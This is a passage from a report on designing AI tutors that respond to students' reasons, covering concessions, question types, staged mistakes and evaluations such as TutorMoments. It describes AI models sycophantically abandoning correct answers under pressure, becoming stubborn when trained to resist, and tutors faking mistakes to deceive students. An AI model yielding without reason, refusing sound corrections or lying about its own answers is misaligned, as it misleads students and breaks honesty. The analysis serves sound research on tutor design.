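| 6. Let students dispute your view of what they know. | Small studies of older software | Check whether disputes bring the tutor's estimates closer to unassisted quiz scores |
| 7. Give less help as the student improves. | Strong that too much help can do harm, weak on when to withdraw it | Randomly assign different schedules, then test without the tutor |
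| 8. Never present a staged mistake or change of mind as real. Use a labelled character instead. | Ethical argument, plus good evidence that scripted characters can teach | Compare a labelled character with a plain explanation of the same mistake |

### Getting and checking a reason

Students who have committed to an answer can compare it with the tutor's. That may be why immediate answers helped the students in Cao and colleagues' study, who had already made an attempt. The tutor also needs to know the student's reasoning to tell a misunderstanding from a different reading of the question.

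If the student goes first, the model reads the student's guess before it answers, and Arvin found that a wrong guess can mislead it. A developer could avoid this by having the model solve the problem in a separate conversation without the guess.

Once the student gives a reason, the tutor has to work out whether it is true and whether it would change the answer. In the two-children problem, a misprint in the textbook may be real but doesn't affect the count of families. Suppose another student says that boys are twice as common as girls. If that were true, the answer would change to 1/2, because 4/9 of families would have two boys and 8/9 would have at least one. But the claim is false, and the problem rules it out. A tutor that checked only whether an objection was true, or only whether it was relevant, would get one of these cases wrong.

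The tutor should write out this check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so when it recalculated, and it usually reached the right answer. But longer replies aren't a complete solution, because they also led Qwen3-4B to abandon somewhat more of its right answers.

### Conceding and holding

A tutor that says only "You're right, it's 1/2" leaves the student to guess what persuaded it. The student may decide that insisting worked, or treat the concession as proof. Naming the assumption it has dropped shows the student which part of the objection mattered. The tutor should also say what it still accepts, such as the count of families.

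No trial has tested whether this helps students. In the physics videos, students learned almost as much from a speaker who explained a mistake as from a character who gave it up, so explaining the mistake may matter more than showing someone give it up.

The tutor also shouldn't exaggerate what the student has achieved. If it has no memory, it can truthfully say "I'm changing my answer", but not "I'll teach this differently from now on".

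When a student only asks "Are you sure?", the tutor should recheck its work before asking for a reason. OpenAI wants its models to raise a concern briefly and then respect the user's decision, without becoming "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". A tutor can't mark a wrong answer as right, but if the student still insists, it can stop arguing and suggest a test that doesn't depend on its authority. For a two-child family picked for having at least one boy, the student could flip two coins 40 times, counting heads as boys. About 30 of the pairs will include at least one head, and about 10 of those will be two heads.

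The tutor should ask for a reason when the student agrees, too, so that typing "OK, 1/3" doesn't end the discussion.

Writing these rules down may not be enough. Lee's instruction not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference to short replies. Shapira and colleagues' prompts telling models to resist the user also made them resist trustworthy corrections.

Training on a single rule carries a similar risk. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. A tutor trained only to withstand pressure might likewise become stubborn in general, which is roughly what happened to Llama-3.1 on one of Ma and colleagues' fact-checking tests. Developers should therefore train rules 3 and 4 together, using pairs of conversations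 that differ only in whether the student offers a good reason. They would still have to test the result, because when Ma and colleagues trained models for both goals, they often failed to improve both.

### Settled, contested and value questions

OpenAI separates factual questions, matters of personal preference, and moral questions. Hand's test of whether people can reasonably disagree also helps to separate settled questions from contested ones. A single economics lesson can include several types of question:

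- *Settled*: What does the standard competitive model predict if the government sets a minimum wage above the market level? It predicts lower employment, and the tutor should say so. It should revise its answer if the student finds a mistake or an unstated condition.
- *Contested*: What does a moderate minimum wage do to employment in practice? The tutor should present the main positions, ask the student to defend one, and raise the best objection to it.
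- *Value*: Is higher pay for many workers worth some lost jobs? The tutor can keep its verdict to itself while checking the student's facts and pointing out any inconsistency.

A tutor that gives no verdict on a value question can still respond to reasons. If the tutor has called a student's argument inconsistent and the student shows that it isn't, the tutor should withdraw the criticism.

Reticence also avoids a problem that Jiang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. A tutor that shared its verdict on a value question might abandon that verdict as readily for a personal story as for a logical argument. The same danger applies to how the tutor classifies questions, because a student who keeps saying "That's just your opinion" might persuade it to treat a settled question as contested.

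### Disputing the tutor's estimate, and needing it less

A tutor that marks 1/2 as wrong may underestimate a student who was thinking of a chance meeting. The student should be able to see that estimate and challenge it. If a student says "I already know this", a language model tutor could check with a short test, as Mr Collins did.

Knowing when to withdraw help is harder, because the Tennessee trial suggests that a run of correct answers is a poor signal. How students do on occasional problems without the tutor would be a better guide.

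The tutor could also gradually let students judge objections themselves. At first it would explain whether an objection bears on the question. Later it would ask the student whether the objection should change the answer before giving its own view. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would give students practice at a judgment they will have to make without the tutor.

### Why not fake a mistake?

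Scripted mistakes in videos helped students learn fractions and physics, so a developer might want a tutor to make similar mistakes on purpose and let the student correct them.

Askell and Carlsmith separate sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. A tutor deceives nobody when it says, "Sam is a made-up student who thinks 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/8. What would you tell Sam?" But it lies if it deliberately gives 3/8 as its own answer, and lies again if it then thanks the student for catching the slip.

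A tutoring company should ban this in the tutor's own specification rather than rely on the underlying model's defaults. Anthropic doesn't allow developers to have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. OpenAI forbids lying by default but lets developers override this with an explicit instruction, although misleading people may break its usage policies.

The strongest evidence for letting a tutor deceive students is an experiment, described by D'Mello and Graesser, in which false feedback helped the learners it confused. But two characters who contradict each other can also confuse learners, and a developer can label both as fictional. A student who discovers that a tutor fakes mistakes has reason to doubt its real corrections, and perhaps its praise. No study has measured how much trust students lose this way, but labelled characters avoid that loss.

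### The rules in a conversation

Suppose a developer has given a tutor the answer 1/3 without noticing that the two-children problem leaves something out. The tutor asks a student for an answer and a reason. The student writes, "1/2, because the other child is either a boy or a girl."

The tutor asks which child is "the other one" if both are boys. The student doesn't know, so the tutor gives its own view. "I get 1/3. Three kinds of family have at least one boy, and only one of the three has two boys."

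"No, it's definitely 1/2," the student writes. "Are you sure?"

The student has pushed back without giving a new reason, so the tutor checks its work and keeps its answer. It says, "I've counted again and I still get 1/3. I'm treating the three kinds of family as equally likely. Can you think of a reason to count one of them less?"

The student thinks about it and asks, "What if we only know about the boy because we ran into one of the kids? In a mixed family we'd have met the girl half the time, so those families should count half as much."

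The tutor works through the new weights and finds that the student is right. "That changes my answer," it replies. "I assumed someone had picked the family for having a boy, but the question doesn't say so. If they did, the answer is still 1/3. If we met one of the children at random, it's 1/2, for the reason you just gave. Your first argument works there too, because now there is a particular 'other' child. Why doesn't it work for the family that someone picked?"

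After the student answers, the tutor poses a new case without offering help. "Suppose we know that the older child is a boy. What is the chance that both are boys, and which of your arguments applies?" The answer is 1/2, and the student's original argument works for this case.

The student insisted once and argued once, and only the argument changed the tutor's answer. The tutor's question about equal likelihood also pointed the student to the weak point in the tutor's own case. A tutor trying only to win the argument would have avoided that question.

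The conversation is honest only because the tutor really started with an incomplete answer. If the developer had supplied both answers, the tutor couldn't honestly present 1/3 as its full view and wait for the student to correct it. It could instead ask how we found out about the boy, or have a labelled character argue for 1/3.

### Testing what the tutor does

Publishing a specification doesn't ensure that a model follows it, as Anthropic acknowledges in the preface to its constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. Tutors need their own tests, and unlike EduFrameTrap, these should include cases in which the student is right.

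Developers should always report unsupported yielding and rational updating together, as separate scores. If they averaged the share of right answers that the tutor keeps under pressure and the share of wrong answers that it corrects after evidence, a tutor that never changed its answer would score 50%, from 100% and 0%. A tutor that accepted whatever the student suggested would also score 50%, from 0% and 100%.

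It is difficult to measure how often a tutor changes its mind when it should if it is rarely wrong. A tutor that gets 95% of 1,000 questions right leaves only 50 wrong answers to test. If it corrects 30 of these, the estimated correction rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Researchers could get more cases by giving the tutor an answer key with known mistakes, which would also show whether it can depart from its key.

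Deciding what a tutor should have done in a real lesson takes a teacher's judgment. Zhang and colleagues used teachers' judgments to build TutorMoments. They collected 462 transcripts of human tutors working online with American students in grades 2 to 7, almost always on mathematics. Experienced teachers read 122 of the transcripts and marked moments when the tutor should have made the work easier to approach or asked for harder thinking. For example, one teacher thought a tutor should have let a student try a problem alone after the student said they didn't need help.

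The researchers then replayed 520 of these moments, half of each type. They gave a language model the real conversation up to that point, and it wrote the tutor's next three messages while another model played the student. Another model scored whether the tutor had given the right kind of support without doing too much of the student's work. Some tutors had only a general instruction to teach well, while others had a detailed prompt about when to help and when to challenge the student.

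| Tutor | Helped well, general prompt | Helped well, detailed prompt | Challenged well, general prompt | Challenged well, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 85.8% | 20.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 89.6% | 22.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 77.3% | 4.6% | 53.1% |

The human tutors scored 45.8% for helping and 18.2% for challenging, but the teachers had looked partly for moments that tutors handled badly.

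With a general prompt, the models rarely challenged students who were ready for it. A detailed prompt made a large difference, which is encouraging for anyone writing a specification. However, that prompt described the trade-off the researchers were scoring, so part of the gain may come from telling the models how they would be scored. With the detailed prompt, most of the models also asked students to justify their answers far more often than the human tutors did. A tutor given a rule about asking for reasons could likewise follow it mechanically.

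Some of the scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 was both a tutor and the scorer, and when Zhang and colleagues checked its scoring against teachers' notes, it had found only 55% of the challenges that the teachers noticed. When several teachers judged whether a moment called for a challenge, they all agreed only 63% of the time. The simulated students also learned unrealistically well, so the replays can't show whether better-scoring tutors teach real students more.

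The replay method would nevertheless suit a test of whether tutors respond to reasons. *TutorBench* (2025) contains 1,490 conversations between a student persona and a tutor persona, and covers several subjects. TutorMoments has the advantage of starting from real lessons. Teachers could mark moments when a student disputes an answer, and researchers could replay each one with four versions of the student's next message:

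1. An objection with no reason
2. A good argument, clearly expressed
3. The same good argument, badly expressed
4. A bad argument, fluently expressed

The conversation before the message would stay the same, so repeated runs would show how much the tutor responds to the quality of the argument and how much to its style. Subject experts would have to judge which arguments are sound, and teachers would have to judge how the tutor should reply. Real examples may be scarce, because few students in the Khanmigo trial wrote any mathematical reasoning.

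A tutor could pass all these tests without teaching anyone to reason, so students also have to be tested without the tutor. A week after the lessons, they could solve new problems and then sort good objections to other people's answers from bad ones. Researchers should report separately how many good objections the students accept and how many bad ones they reject, because a student who always accepts objections, or never does, can look half competent if the two results are averaged, just as a tutor can.

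### Who decides what is settled?

A developer, an exam board or a teacher has to decide which answers the tutor treats as settled, and they may disagree. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, while a school may want its tutor to follow the curriculum. The tutor can tell the student what the evidence supports and what the curriculum expects. If the mark scheme accepts only 1/3 but the wording allows 1/2, the student needs to know both facts.

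Developers may also have views of their own. In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic lets developers change some of Claude's even-handed defaults. Schools could require suppliers to disclose any instruction to favour one side of a contested question. They could also have teachers review the answers that students dispute most often, so that one student's good objection improves the tutor for everyone.

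### Age, subject and what students like

The right balance probably depends on the student's age. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains that OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 because teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Younger children may need even more adjustment. They can give a reason aloud or with toy houses long before they can type one, and the adult in the village experiment stopped when a child seemed stuck. Older beginners may also want a firmer tutor, since new university students seemed to gain more from an authoritarian lecturer than advanced students did.

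The subject being taught affects which rule matters most. In school mathematics a good tutor is seldom wrong, so it will mostly need to hold its position and explain why. In history, a student may have a source the tutor hasn't seen, so the tutor will need to revise more often. The student's claim will also be harder to check, because the tutor can redo a calculation but can't confirm what a document says without reading it. The most honest reply may then be "If your source is accurate, that would change my answer."

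Students may prefer a tutor that breaks these rules, much as people who discussed personal problems with Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots tended to prefer the sycophantic one. A company that trains its tutor on students' ratings could gradually teach it to give in.

But what students enjoy in the moment may differ from what they want from a tutor overall. Davies reports that many of the new English standards reflect what students asked for in a consultation on AI in education. Developers could also ask for ratings later, after students have seen how they did on a test without the tutor. The Turkish students overestimated how much GPT Tutor had helped them, so a rating at the end of a lesson is a poor measure of learning.
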